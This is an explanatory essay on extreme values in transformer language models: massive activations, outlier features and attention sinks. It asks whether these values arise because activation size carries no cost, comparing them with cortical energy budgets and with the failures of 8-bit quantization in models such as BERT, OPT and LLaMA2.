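# Massive activations, outlier features and attention sinks as products of costless neural activity

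## How transformers compute, and the three kinds of extreme value

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost every current large language model. It turns text into a grid of numbers, passes the grid through dozens of processing steps, and uses the result to predict the next word. Most numbers in the grid stay small, but a handful grow thousands of times larger and appear in the same few columns whatever the text is about. Many of the components that move information between words also direct most of their attention to a word or punctuation mark that carries almost no information. Researchers distinguish three phenomena: massive activations, outlier features and attention sinks.

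Engineers first encountered these extreme values as a problem, because they cause errors in low-precision arithmetic. A brain uses energy for every spike a neuron fires, while a transformer uses no more energy for a large number than for a small one, so the extreme values may exist because large activations require no extra energy. This is an inference from the contrast, and no published study seems to have directly compared massive activations with the energy used by neurons.

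### Tokens, channels and the residual stream

Meta's Llama models make a good reference case. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Shangwen Sun, Alfredo Canziani and colleagues, 2026) points out that later open models such as Qwen and Mistral adopted much of their design. Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, notes how closely the models of 2024 and 2025 still resemble GPT-2, from 2019.

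A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. An embedding table then gives each token a vector, a list of d numbers. In LLaMA2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, d is 4,096. Each position in the list is called a channel, and the number at one token and one channel is called an activation. A sentence of ten tokens fills a grid of about 40,000 activations.

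The vectors go through a stack of blocks, 64 of them in LLaMA2-7B, in which attention blocks alternate with feed-forward blocks. No block replaces a token's vector. Each block computes something from the vector and adds the result to it:

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + Fᵢ(RMSNorm(hᵢ))

Here hᵢ is the vector before block i and Fᵢ is the block's computation. The running sum is called the residual stream. Because blocks only add to it, a large number that an early block puts into a channel stays there until a later block adds its negative.

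The formula also shows that a block works on a normalized copy of the residual stream. This is the pre-norm design, which *LLaMA* (2023) describes as normalizing the input of each sub-layer instead of its output. A pre-norm network never resets the size of the residual stream itself, whereas the original transformer reset it at every block by normalizing after the addition.

The normalization step, RMSNorm, comes from Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*. It divides a vector by its root-mean-square size:

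RMS(h) = √((h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²) / d)

RMSNorm(h) = h / RMS(h)

A learned scale factor for each channel follows, which one can fold into the weights of the next step. If we multiply h by any positive number α, the output does not change:

RMSNorm(αh) = αh / RMS(αh) = αh / (α · RMS(h)) = RMSNorm(h)

RMSNorm therefore passes on only the direction of the vector. Its output stays the same when all channels are scaled together, but not when one channel is scaled alone. Suppose all 4,096 activations of a token are 0.2. After RMSNorm, each is 1. If a single activation is raised to 2,622, the root-mean-square size rises to about 41. The large activation then comes out as 64 and the other 4,095 as roughly 0.005, so the vector points almost entirely along one channel.

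Shangwen Sun and colleagues prove that no value can exceed √d after normalization, so the maximum is 64 when d is 4,096. Raising the activation another tenfold, to 26,220, would leave its normalized value at 64 and reduce the others to 0.0005. The next block would receive nearly the same input however large the activation became.

### Attention and feed-forward blocks

Tokens exchange information only in the attention blocks. Each block contains several heads, 32 in LLaMA2-7B. A head multiplies the normalized vector of every token by three learned matrices, which gives a query q, a key k and a value v for each token. It then scores token j for token i by the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

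sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d_head

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢᵢ))

The head's output at token i is the average of the values v, weighted by Aᵢⱼ. The block joins the outputs of its heads, multiplies them by one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

The sum in the denominator stops at token i because of the causal mask. The mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Without it, a model in training could copy the next token from its input instead of predicting it. The mask also means that the first token can attend only to itself, with weight 1, while every later token can attend to it.

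Softmax forces a head's attention weights to be positive and sum to one, so the head must distribute all of its attention even when no earlier token is relevant. The usual explanation of attention sinks starts from this constraint.

A feed-forward block works on one token at a time. In Llama it has the SwiGLU form, which Shazeer proposed in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it. For a normalized vector x the block computes

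F(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x))

The matrices W_gate and W_up each expand x, typically to three or four times its width. The operation ⊙ multiplies the two results entry by entry, and W_down brings the product back to d channels. SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is close to zero when z is very negative and close to z when z is large and positive. When z is large and positive, both factors grow in proportion to the size of x, so their product grows with the square of that size. A single feed-forward block can therefore produce a very large number, and most massive activations in Llama models begin that way.

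### One number, one channel, one token

Mingjie Sun, Xinlei Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, ranked the activations in the residual stream of several models by magnitude. Their figures for LLaMA2-7B, its larger sibling and Mixtral-8x7B, a model from the French company Mistral, look like this:

| Activation, by rank | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B | Mixtral-8x7B |
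|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 2,622 | 1,264 | 7,100 |
| 2nd | 1,547 | 781 | 5,296 |
| 3rd | 802 | 51 | 1,014.5 |
| 4th | 477.3 | 50.5 | 467.8 |
| 5th | 156.9 | 47.1 | 302.8 |
| 10th | 45.7 | 43.5 | 182.8 |
| 100th | 10.6 | 16.6 | 90.8 |
| Top 1% | 1.1 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Top 10% | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Median | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

A **massive activation**, in their definition, is a single activation whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median of the hidden state (the whole grid at that depth). Of the roughly 40,000 activations in the LLaMA2-7B example, four qualify. The fifth largest, at 156.9, exceeds 100 but is too small relative to the median. The four are in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token of the text and at the first period or line break. A text with neither a period nor a line break has only two massive activations.

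The thresholds are rough and don't suit every model. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) finds the same pattern in small models whose largest values stay well below 100. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) applied a version of the test to 24 recent model checkpoints, taking the median over the token's own vector, and 20 passed. Qwen2.5-1.5B failed despite a peak of 7,968, because the rest of that token's vector was also large and the ratio was only about 574. Three Qwen3.5 models failed because their peaks were small, between 122 and 956. Google's Gemma 3 27B, by contrast, reached 696,320. Models reported as having no massive activations can therefore be very different from one another, and Chen and colleagues prefer to report the maximum itself.

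An **outlier feature** is a whole channel. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) counts a channel as an outlier feature if its activations reach a magnitude of at least 6.0 in at least 25% of layers and at 6% or more of tokens. These activations can be much smaller than massive activations, but they must be far more widespread. In a text of 4,096 tokens, 6% is about 246 tokens, so a channel that reaches 6.0 at only two tokens doesn't qualify. Mingjie Sun and colleagues ran this test on LLaMA2-7B, also requiring a channel to pass on more than 90 of 100 texts, and found 10 outlier features. None of them was channel 1415 or 2533, where the model's massive activations occur. In LLaMA2-13B they found 25 outlier features, again with no overlap.

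The same channel can still carry a massive activation and be an outlier feature. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which calls outlier features residual sinks, reports an example in Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, where channel 1423 exceeds 1,000 at the first token and is unusually large at most other tokens too. Outlier features can also appear without massive activations. In Qwen3-Next, the largest measured activation was 38.5, far too small to count as massive, yet channel 1572 was consistently large compared with other channels across tokens.

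Measurements of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS conflict. Qiu and colleagues report outlier features but no massive activations, whereas Chen and colleagues record a peak value of 43,008 in the version with 20 billion weights and find that it meets the test for massive activations. Qiu and colleagues plotted averages over all layers, while Chen and colleagues searched about 19.5 million tokens for the single largest value. This difference in method may explain part of the gap.

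An **attention sink** is a token, and what makes it extreme is the attention it receives. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, require both exceptionally high attention and little information in the token itself, since a token that earns its attention is no anomaly. The usual measure comes from Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. For each head they average the attention that the first token receives from all T tokens of a text, itself included:

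α₁ = (A₁₁ + A₂₁ + … + A_T₁) / T

Gu and colleagues count a head as a sink head if its α₁ is above 0.3, and define the sink ratio as the share of such heads in the whole model. They use texts of 64 tokens, so α₁ would be about 0.07 if every token spread its attention evenly over the tokens visible to it. The threshold is roughly four times that. The sink ratio is 92.47% in LLaMA2-7B (some 950 of its 1,024 heads), 77.00% in GPT2-XL and 99.02% in LLaMA3-8B. When they fed LLaMA2-7B random tokens instead of sentences, its ratio was still 90.13%.

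Gu and colleagues concede that there is no principled reason to set the threshold at 0.3. The exact value seems to matter little, since *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) found the same trends in its own experiments with values from 0.2 to 0.5. The kind of rule matters more. Su and colleagues cite one that requires a token to receive 1,000 times the average total attention. Every token gives out exactly one unit of attention, so the average total is 1, and no token in a text shorter than 1,000 tokens could qualify.

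The token with the massive activations, called the spike token, is usually also an attention sink, although Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that changes to the architecture can separate massive activations from attention sinks.

### Quantization, Adam and weight decay

Quantization means storing numbers in few bits. In the common 8-bit scheme that Dettmers and colleagues describe, a computer divides a group of numbers by the largest magnitude among them, multiplies by 127 and rounds to whole numbers. One huge value therefore makes the rounding coarser for the whole group. If all of LLaMA2-7B's 40,000 activations shared one scale, the gap between storable values would be 2,622 / 127, or about 21, and any activation with a magnitude below about 10 would round to zero. Going by the table, only around a hundred activations would stay nonzero. Real systems avoid this extreme by using many smaller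 groups, each with its own scale.

The other two terms belong to training, in which an optimizer changes the weights a little at a time to reduce a loss, the measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. The gradient gives, for each weight, the direction and steepness of the change in loss. Adam, the optimizer of Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its square, and moves the weight by an amount proportional to m / √v. Each weight's step thus depends on its own gradient history, and multiplying all gradients by a constant leaves the steps unchanged. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed how to combine the two without letting Adam's scaling distort the decay. In their method, AdamW, the update of a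 weight θ is

θ ← θ − η · m / (√v + ε) − ηλθ

where η is the learning rate, ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and λ the strength of the decay. (The full method also corrects m and v for starting at zero.) *Llama 2* (2023) reports λ = 0.1, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as the typical value for language models.

The last term of that update penalizes large weights. It affects activations only indirectly, through the weights that produce them, and the standard loss has no term for activation size. In a 16-bit format, storing 2,622 takes no more memory than storing 0.2. Would a network trained with a penalty on activation size contain such large values?

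## What activity costs in brains, on chips and in training

Brains are the best-studied networks in which stronger activity takes more energy. A neuron signals with spikes, brief electrical pulses of nearly uniform size, so it can send a stronger signal only by firing more often. Each spike lets sodium ions into the cell, which uses ATP, the molecule that supplies its energy, to pump them out. The spike also sets off currents in the neurons that receive it, and they have to pump ions too. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) cites measurements in which the sodium entering per spike hardly changed at rates up to 300 spikes a second. If that holds generally, the energy needed for a neuron's signals is roughly proportional to its firing rate.

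### The energy budget of the cortex

*The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) estimates that a spike in the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, uses about 2.4 billion ATP molecules. Just over half of this energy is used for the currents in receiving neurons, and another third for carrying the spike along the axon, the cell's output fibre.

Lennie then worked out how many spikes the cortex can afford. It uses about 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP a minute, and half of that runs the ion pumps. Keeping every cell at its resting voltage takes 1.3 × 10²¹, which leaves 3.9 × 10²⁰ for spikes. Pumping out the ions from one spike takes 2.2 × 10⁹, and the cortex has 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons, so the average neuron can fire

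3.9 × 10²⁰ / (60 × 2.2 × 10⁹ × 1.9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 0.16 times a second

or about once every six seconds. Lennie counts ten spikes in 200 milliseconds (50 a second) as a strong signal. At that rate the budget supports 1 neuron in 312 at any one time, provided that all the others are silent. An average of 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

Other estimates allow more activity. Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, whose rodent model Lennie scaled up, allowed up to 15% of neurons to be active at once. They attributed 47% of signalling energy to the spikes themselves, assuming that four times the theoretical minimum of sodium enters the cell, a figure taken from the squid giant axon. Later measurements in mammals put it at 1.24 times the minimum, and Howarth and colleagues reduced the spikes' share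 to 21%. Applying the same correction to Lennie's figures raises the sustainable rate from 0.16 to about 0.22 spikes a second. When Lennie set several uncertain quantities to extreme values at once, the rate still came to only 0.94. According to the review *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, the older estimates may understate the energy needed to recycle the packets of transmitter that synapses release, and correcting for this would lower the rate again.

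A silent human cortical neuron still uses 8.6 × 10⁸ ATP molecules a second to maintain its resting voltage, about a third of the energy needed for one spike. When it fires 50 times a second, its spikes use more than 100 times as much energy as its resting voltage does. Levy and Baxter (1996) showed in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes* that the more energy a spike uses relative to silence, the smaller the share of neurons that should be active. With Lennie's energy estimates, the optimal share is about 3%.

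Demanding tasks also raise the brain's total energy use by only 5% over rest, according to an analysis reported in Quanta Magazine (2025). The energy for extra activity in one region therefore has to come largely from what other regions would have used.

Neurons can still fire fast for short periods. Lennie cites rates of up to 100 spikes a second in monkeys performing a task. A neuron needs about a millisecond to recover after each spike, which limits it to around 1,000 a second. Nautilus reports that only the most active 3 to 20% of cortical cells fire at 10 to 100 spikes a second, and that a small population fires hundreds or thousands of times more often than others. A large ratio between the busiest neuron and a typical one is therefore normal in a brain, where the energy budget limits total firing.

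### LLaMA2-7B on a neuron's budget

If an activation used energy in proportion to its magnitude, as a neuron does in proportion to its firing rate, we could infer hypothetical energy figures from the magnitudes that Mingjie Sun and colleagues published.

In the ten-token text, 40,000 activations with a typical size of 0.2 would cost 8,000 units. The four massive activations would add

2,622 + 1,547 + 802 + 477 = 5,448 units

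or about 40% of the new total, for one activation in ten thousand. If the median stood for one spike a second, the largest would need about 13,000 a second. That is more than ten times the physical ceiling. At Lennie's average of 0.16 spikes a second, it would use up the allowance of some 82,000 neurons.

The 40% share depends on the assumed mean magnitude of the activations. The mean is higher than the median, and if it were 0.3 instead of 0.2, the share would fall to 31%. The length of the text matters far more. A text of 4,096 tokens has 16.8 million activations in the same grid but still only those four massive ones, and their share drops to about 0.16%. The form of the charge also matters. If it were proportional to the *square* of each activation, the four massive activations would account for more than 95% of it on the ten-token text and most of it even on the long text.

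The analogy between activations and firing rates also fails in several ways. Activations, unlike firing rates, can be negative, and they have no duration. If we treat successive tokens as moments in time, a massive activation looks like a very short burst in an otherwise quiet channel, which is the kind of activity a neuron's energy supply can most easily support.

A pre-norm transformer could also avoid much of a penalty on the absolute size of its activations by shrinking them all together, an option neurons lack. Each block uses only the direction of a token's vector, so dividing the embeddings and every block's output by 1,000 would leave the model's function unchanged. The largest activation would fall to 2.6 and the median to 0.0002, but the largest would still be 13,000 times the median. A test of such a penalty therefore has to measure this ratio as well as the maximum.

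Massive activations appear in the same few channels whatever the text is about. This repetition would perhaps be the strangest thing about them in a brain, which would be using a great deal of energy to send a predictable signal.

### Why magnitude costs almost nothing on a digital chip

bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, stores a number's sign in one bit, its exponent (the power of two) in eight and its fraction in seven. The same circuit multiplies small values such as 0.2 and large ones such as 2,622. Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026) conclude in *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* that energy use in ordinary processors and graphics chips (GPUs) is not analogous to that in neural tissue, because these chips execute every operation however weak the connection.

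The power a GPU draws depends partly on the values it processes. Bhalachandra and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, ran the same large matrix multiplication on an NVIDIA A100 with a single repeated value and then with random values. The GPU drew 159 watts more with the random values, an increase of 67%. Gregersen, Patel and Choukse (2024), in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, kept the shapes and sizes of the matrices fixed, varied the distribution, placement and similarity of the inputs, and found differences in power of almost 40%.

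The values in a matrix multiplication can even change how fast a chip completes it. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, noticed this by accident when two supposedly equivalent programs took different times because one had loaded uninitialized weights. In a follow-up test on a newer NVIDIA chip, a batch of matrix multiplications finished 39% sooner with weights of zero than with normally distributed random weights. This is plausibly because the chip slows its clock when it reaches its power limit, and zeros keep it further from that limit. Tao and colleagues did not record power or clock speed in that test, so they leave the cause open.

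None of this means that large numbers take more energy. A circuit uses energy when its bits switch between 0 and 1, and Bhalachandra and colleagues found that energy use depended less on the values in a matrix than on how much they changed from one row or column to the next. In bfloat16, for example, going from 0.2 to 2,622 flips six of the eight exponent bits, while going from 1 to 2 flips all eight. In any case, four unusually large numbers among 40,000 could hardly affect the total energy used.

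Vastola and Gershman (2026), in *Temporal Smoothness Constraints on Efficient Neurobiological Codes Imply Temporal Specialization*, propose that brains also use energy to change their activity. Most models of neural energy use count only the activity itself, but a neuron that responds quickly needs more ion channels, and these increase the energy it takes to run. A penalty on changes alone would not discourage large activations that stay constant in a network.

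Moving data takes far more energy than calculating with it. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* gives about 20 femtojoules for adding two 32-bit numbers and about 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, a ratio of roughly 64,000. Communication also dominates in the brain, where Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, put the ratio at 35. But the energy used for communication depends on the number of spikes in a brain and the number of bits on a chip. Engineers therefore save energy on a chip by storing numbers in fewer bits. Reducing the size of the values saves nothing, and large values become a problem only when few bits are used to store them.

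### Spiking hardware

Some experimental chips communicate in spikes, and on these a large value takes more resources to send than a small one. In the simplest scheme, a neuron can send at most one spike per time step, and each spike stands for a fixed amount. The value is the number of spikes multiplied by that amount.

In this scheme, if one spike stands for 0.2, LLaMA2-7B's median activation takes one spike and its largest takes 13,110, so every layer takes at least 13,110 time steps. If we allow only 16 steps, each spike has to stand for at least 164, and almost every activation in the grid rounds to zero. This is the same rounding problem as in 8-bit quantization, with time steps in place of bits. LAS, a method for converting trained language models into spiking ones, uses a special kind of neuron for the outliers, so that spikes from ordinary neurons can stand for small values without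 requiring many time steps.

Converting a trained network to a spiking one shows that extreme values take many spikes to represent. Because conversion happens after training, it doesn't show whether the network would have developed those values if training had penalized them.

### Networks that learned under a charge

In *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) trained networks with a penalty on activity from the start. The units in a recurrent network feed back into one another from one time step to the next. Each network had 784 units, one for every pixel of a small image, and received images of handwritten digits in numerical order, with 0 following 9. The images drove the units through fixed connections, so a network could not save energy by ignoring its input. Training changed only the connections between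 units.

Ali and colleagues trained their networks only to minimize energy. For each unit, they added the input from the image to the input from the other units and penalized the absolute value of the sum, called the preactivation. Although the objective had no term for prediction, the networks learned to anticipate the next digit and to send inhibition in the shape of that digit, which cancelled much of the incoming image. The cancellation became more precise as a sequence went on.

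About 17 units in each network specialized in prediction, mostly at pixels that are usually black and so were otherwise little used. When Ali and colleagues disabled these units, the networks could no longer use the earlier digits to improve their predictions. Instead, they produced one blurred prediction that resembled the median of all the digits. This is good evidence that prediction was part of how the networks saved energy.

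The result depended on what the penalty covered. In a second set of networks, Ali and colleagues penalized only the units' outputs. These networks were less active than the first set, but they relied on strong, indiscriminate inhibition, and the extra signaling between units raised their total energy use. Adding a penalty on the weights brought the total down to a competitive level, though the inhibition stayed broad. Penalizing a transformer's residual stream might likewise increase other quantities, such as the size of the weights or of the values inside the blocks.

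Ali and colleagues' networks had no other task, whereas a language model under a charge would also have to predict text. An older line of work, sparse coding, combines the two demands. Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert (2026), in *Binary Sparse Codes*, describe the version that Olshausen and Field introduced in 1996, which minimizes

‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is a small patch of a photograph, D is a set of learned features and z is the activity of each feature. The first term measures how badly the features reconstruct the patch. The second adds up the absolute activities and multiplies the sum by λ. In this case too, penalizing activity changed what the system learned to represent. When trained on natural images, the features became short, oriented edges, much like those that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to.

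Making activity sparser usually loses some information. Ramos and colleagues compared four ways of producing sparse binary codes and found that the methods that preserved the most information about the input produced less sparse codes. Massive activations could be an exception, because a value that hardly depends on the text carries little information about it. Removing one might do very little harm, unless the rest of the network uses it as a fixed reference.

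### Three senses of "free"

The claim that large activations are "free" can mean that they use no extra energy, that the training loss does not penalize them, or that they do not affect the forward pass (the computation from input text to predicted token).

It is nearly true that greater activity uses no extra energy on digital hardware, but this cannot explain anything on its own. Energy shaped brains because animals that wasted it were at a disadvantage. A language model's loss does not include energy use, so even the 67% difference that Bhalachandra and colleagues measured does not affect how the optimizer changes the weights. If a chip used ten times as much power for large numbers, ordinary training on it would use more electricity but produce the same model.

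The absence of a penalty in the loss does affect what a network learns, although weight decay may already act as an indirect charge.

The last sense, no effect on the forward computation, does not hold when a massive activation first appears, because RMSNorm then shrinks the rest of that token's vector almost to nothing. It nearly holds after that, because further growth barely changes what the next block receives. RMSNorm normalizes each token separately, so the other tokens' normalized vectors in that block do not change at all.

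More exactly, the hypothesis is that extreme values exist because the loss has no term that rises with their size and because, beyond a certain point, increasing them hardly changes the forward computation. It does not depend directly on large numbers taking little electricity to process.

### Three predictions

If large activations exist only because nothing penalizes them, adding a penalty should remove them with little harm to the model's quality. If the model then predicts text noticeably worse, the extreme values were probably doing something it could not do with smaller activations. The extreme values might also vanish while the model does the same job by other means, so a test has to measure what the attention heads and blocks do afterwards as well as the loss.

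The size of the extreme values should also follow the strength of the charge. A toy calculation shows how. Suppose that a massive activation of size x is useful because it drowns out the rest of its token's vector, which has length r. After normalization, what remains of the rest is roughly proportional to r/x. If the loss rises in proportion to that remainder, with some constant k, and we add a charge of λ per unit of size, the total is

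kr/x + λx

which is smallest at x = √(kr/λ). Without a charge there is no best size, and x gains a little from growing for as long as training lasts. With one, a charge 100 times as strong makes the activation 10 times smaller. If the charge is on the square of x, the best size is the cube root of kr/2λ, and the same increase makes it only about 4.6 times smaller. The exact exponents depend on the assumed form of the loss, but a gradual decline should appear under many similar assumptions. A sudden disappearance at some strength of charge would suggest that the activation is useful only above a minimum size.

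Finally, if the absence of a penalty on activity is enough by itself to produce extreme values, every network trained without one should develop them. This is the riskiest of the predictions, because a single clear exception would refute it. Qwen3-Next, whose largest measured activation is 38.5, already looks like an exception, unless some part of its design or training acts as a hidden penalty. An exception would still be compatible with the weaker claim that the lack of a penalty permits extreme values while something else in the architecture or the optimizer produces them.

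## Outlier features and the failure of 8-bit quantization, from 2021

Some of the earliest evidence about extreme values comes from BERT, a Google model that fills in hidden words from the text on both sides. BERT-base has 110 million weights, 768 channels and 12 layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. Every layer ends with LayerNorm, an older method that works like RMSNorm but also subtracts the mean. It then multiplies each channel by a learned scaling factor and adds a learned bias.

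### Two channels in BERT

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) searched for channels whose scaling factor and bias both lay at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two, numbers 308 and 381. Setting their scaling factors and biases to zero throughout the model, a change to only 48 numbers, raised the loss on hidden words from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same to two random channels raised it to 2.31. In RoBERTa, a model of the same design, zeroing 48 such numbers raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85.

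These channels behave like outlier features. In a brief check, Kovaleva and colleagues found abnormally large values in them at up to 95% of tokens. Two published copies of BERT-base have their outliers in different channels and with different signs, so the positions seem to arise by chance during training. BERT normalizes *after* each addition, which resets the size of a token's vector at every block, but the learned scaling factors restore the outliers each time.

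Zeroing the two channels did more harm after fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task, than before it. Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on each of eight language tests and then zeroed the channels. Its score for judging whether one sentence follows from another fell by 27.9 points from 84.1, and its score for rating how similar two sentences are fell by 44.1 points from 88.8. When they zeroed the channels before fine-tuning, no score fell by more than 2.9 points.

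Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues replicated the damage and looked for its cause in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (2022). They found that the size of a token's values in the two channels correlated with how often the token occurs in BERT's training text. Without the channels, BERT predicted common words too often and rare words not often enough. Many of BERT's heads attend mainly to punctuation and to the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, but in the layer they plotted, removing the channels eliminated this pattern.

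The evidence that word frequency causes outliers is mixed. Puccetti and colleagues found no outliers in a protein model and an audio model, each with only 30 to 40 distinct tokens, which fits the idea. But they found them in a vision transformer, where removing two channels lowered accuracy at sorting images into 100 classes from 92.5% to 84.9%. Image patches have no vocabulary, so word frequency cannot be the whole explanation.

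### How one large value spoils 8-bit rounding

Rounding to 8 bits has the opposite effect from these deletions, because it preserves the outliers and destroys the values around them. In the earlier example, where all of LLaMA2-7B's activations share one scale, each step is about 20.6. The table takes some of the magnitudes that Mingjie Sun and colleagues published, rounds them to whole steps and converts them back:

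| Activation | Original | Steps after rounding | Recovered value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 2,622 | 127 | 2,622 |
| 4th | 477.3 | 23 | 474.9 |
| 10th | 45.7 | 2 | 41.3 |
| 100th | 10.6 | 1 | 20.6 |
| Median | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Of the hundred or so activations that don't round to zero, the smallest are rounded up to about twice their size. Without the four massive activations, the largest value would be 156.9 and a step would be 1.24, so nearly a tenth of the activations would stay nonzero instead of a quarter of one percent.

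This example exaggerates what happens in practice. An 8-bit model rounds the inputs to its matrix multiplications after RMSNorm has shrunk the spike token's vector. Without the learned scale factors, that vector's largest activation is at most 64, while other tokens' activations have a typical size of 1. A single scale for all tokens would then have steps of about 0.5, which is coarse but keeps some information. Giving each token its own scale limits the coarse rounding to the spike token, whose other activations are close to zero anyway.

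Giving each token its own scale does not help against an outlier feature, because the feature is large at most tokens and stretches nearly every token's scale. Xiao, Lin and colleagues tested this in *SmoothQuant* (2022) on OPT-66B, a Meta model with 66 billion weights. Its average accuracy on four tests was 69.5% in 16-bit arithmetic, 33.1% in 8-bit with one scale for the whole grid, and 32.9% with one scale per token. With one scale per channel, it was 69.4%. Outlier features, rather than isolated massive activations, must therefore have caused almost all of the loss.

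Scales for channels would solve the problem if chips could use them efficiently. A matrix multiplication computes

Yᵢₖ = Xᵢ₁W₁ₖ + Xᵢ₂W₂ₖ + … + X_idW_dk

where i is the token and the sum runs over the d channels. The chip is fast because it multiplies and adds whole numbers without interruption and applies the scales at the end. Token i's scale is the same in every product, so it can wait until then. A channel's scale differs from one product to the next, so the chip would have to apply it inside the sum, and Xiao and colleagues note that the fast circuits do not tolerate such interruptions.

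### LLM.int8() and the threshold at 6.7 billion weights

Dettmers and colleagues solved this in 2022 by splitting the matrix multiplication in two. Their method, LLM.int8(), uses 16 bits for channels that contain a value of 6.0 or more and 8 bits for the rest, which hold more than 99.9% of the values. It then adds the two results. In models of up to 13 billion weights, at most seven channels needed 16 bits.

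They measured the effect in perplexity, a transformation of the loss that gives roughly the number of equally likely next tokens among which a model is choosing. Lower is better:

| Arithmetic | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 25.65 | 15.91 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| 8-bit, one scale per matrix | 87.76 | 16.55 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| 8-bit, one scale per token and per output | 35.84 | 16.82 | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
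| The same, with outlier channels in 16-bit | 25.83 | 15.93 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

Under ordinary 8-bit rounding, the 13-billion-parameter model performed worse than the 6.7-billion-parameter one. Keeping a handful of channels in 16 bits restored the larger model's full-precision performance.

Dettmers and colleagues also counted outlier features in models of different sizes and found that they spread abruptly between 6 and 6.7 billion weights. The share of layers with outlier features rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of affected tokens from 35% to 75%. At 6.7 billion weights, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same six channels. Deleting the outlier channels raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000% and lowered the average of each head's largest attention weight from about 40% to 20%. Deleting seven random channels raised perplexity by 0.1%.

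The data of Dettmers and colleagues already gave reasons to doubt many researchers' view that this property emerges with scale. When they plotted the outliers against perplexity instead of size, the jump became a smooth curve, so better models had more outliers whatever their size. The jump also fell between GPT-J, the only 6-billion-parameter model in the comparison, and a 6.7-billion-parameter model. The research group EleutherAI made the first and Meta made the second, so the two differed in training as well as size. Quantization also harmed small models, since using one scale per matrix more than tripled the perplexity of the 125-million-parameter model.

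### The same architecture with different training

Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, tested whether a model's size or its training was responsible for the loss of accuracy in 8 bits. Among existing large models, OPT-175B lost much of its accuracy, while BLOOM-176B, which is nearly the same size, lost little. They kept the architecture fixed, trained a series of 6-billion-parameter models from scratch with one or two settings changed at a time, and measured how much accuracy each lost when they rounded its weights and activations to 8 bits.

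- **Weight decay.** With a strength of 0.001, the model lost 1.36% of its accuracy. With 0.1, it lost 0.09%.
- **Gradient clipping.** This method shrinks any gradient whose overall length exceeds a limit. It reduced the loss of accuracy in a model with very weak weight decay.
- **Dropout.** This method sets a random share of each block's outputs to zero during training. The larger the share, the more accuracy the model lost in rounding.
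- **Number format.** Models trained in fp16, a 16-bit format with five exponent bits, lost more than models trained in bfloat16, which has eight and so covers a far wider range. With fp16 and a weight decay of 0.01, the loss was 1.73%.

Ahmadian and colleagues then trained a model with 52 billion weights using the most favorable settings: strong weight decay, gradient clipping, no dropout and bfloat16. On three tests, rounding it to 8 bits reduced its accuracy by 0.01%, compared with about 42% for OPT-66B, the closest OPT model in size. A transformer with far more than 6.7 billion weights can therefore work without the outliers that make 8-bit arithmetic fail. BLOOM is also consistent with this result, because its developers trained it in bfloat16, whereas Meta trained OPT in fp16.

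The weight-decay result is an early sign that a penalty during training can reduce the problem, even when it applies to weights rather than activations. The size of the effect is less clear. The differences from weight decay and number format were below two percent, far smaller than OPT's collapse, so something else in OPT's training or design probably contributed. However, the models in these comparisons were only partly trained, and the damage from rounding was still growing with further training.

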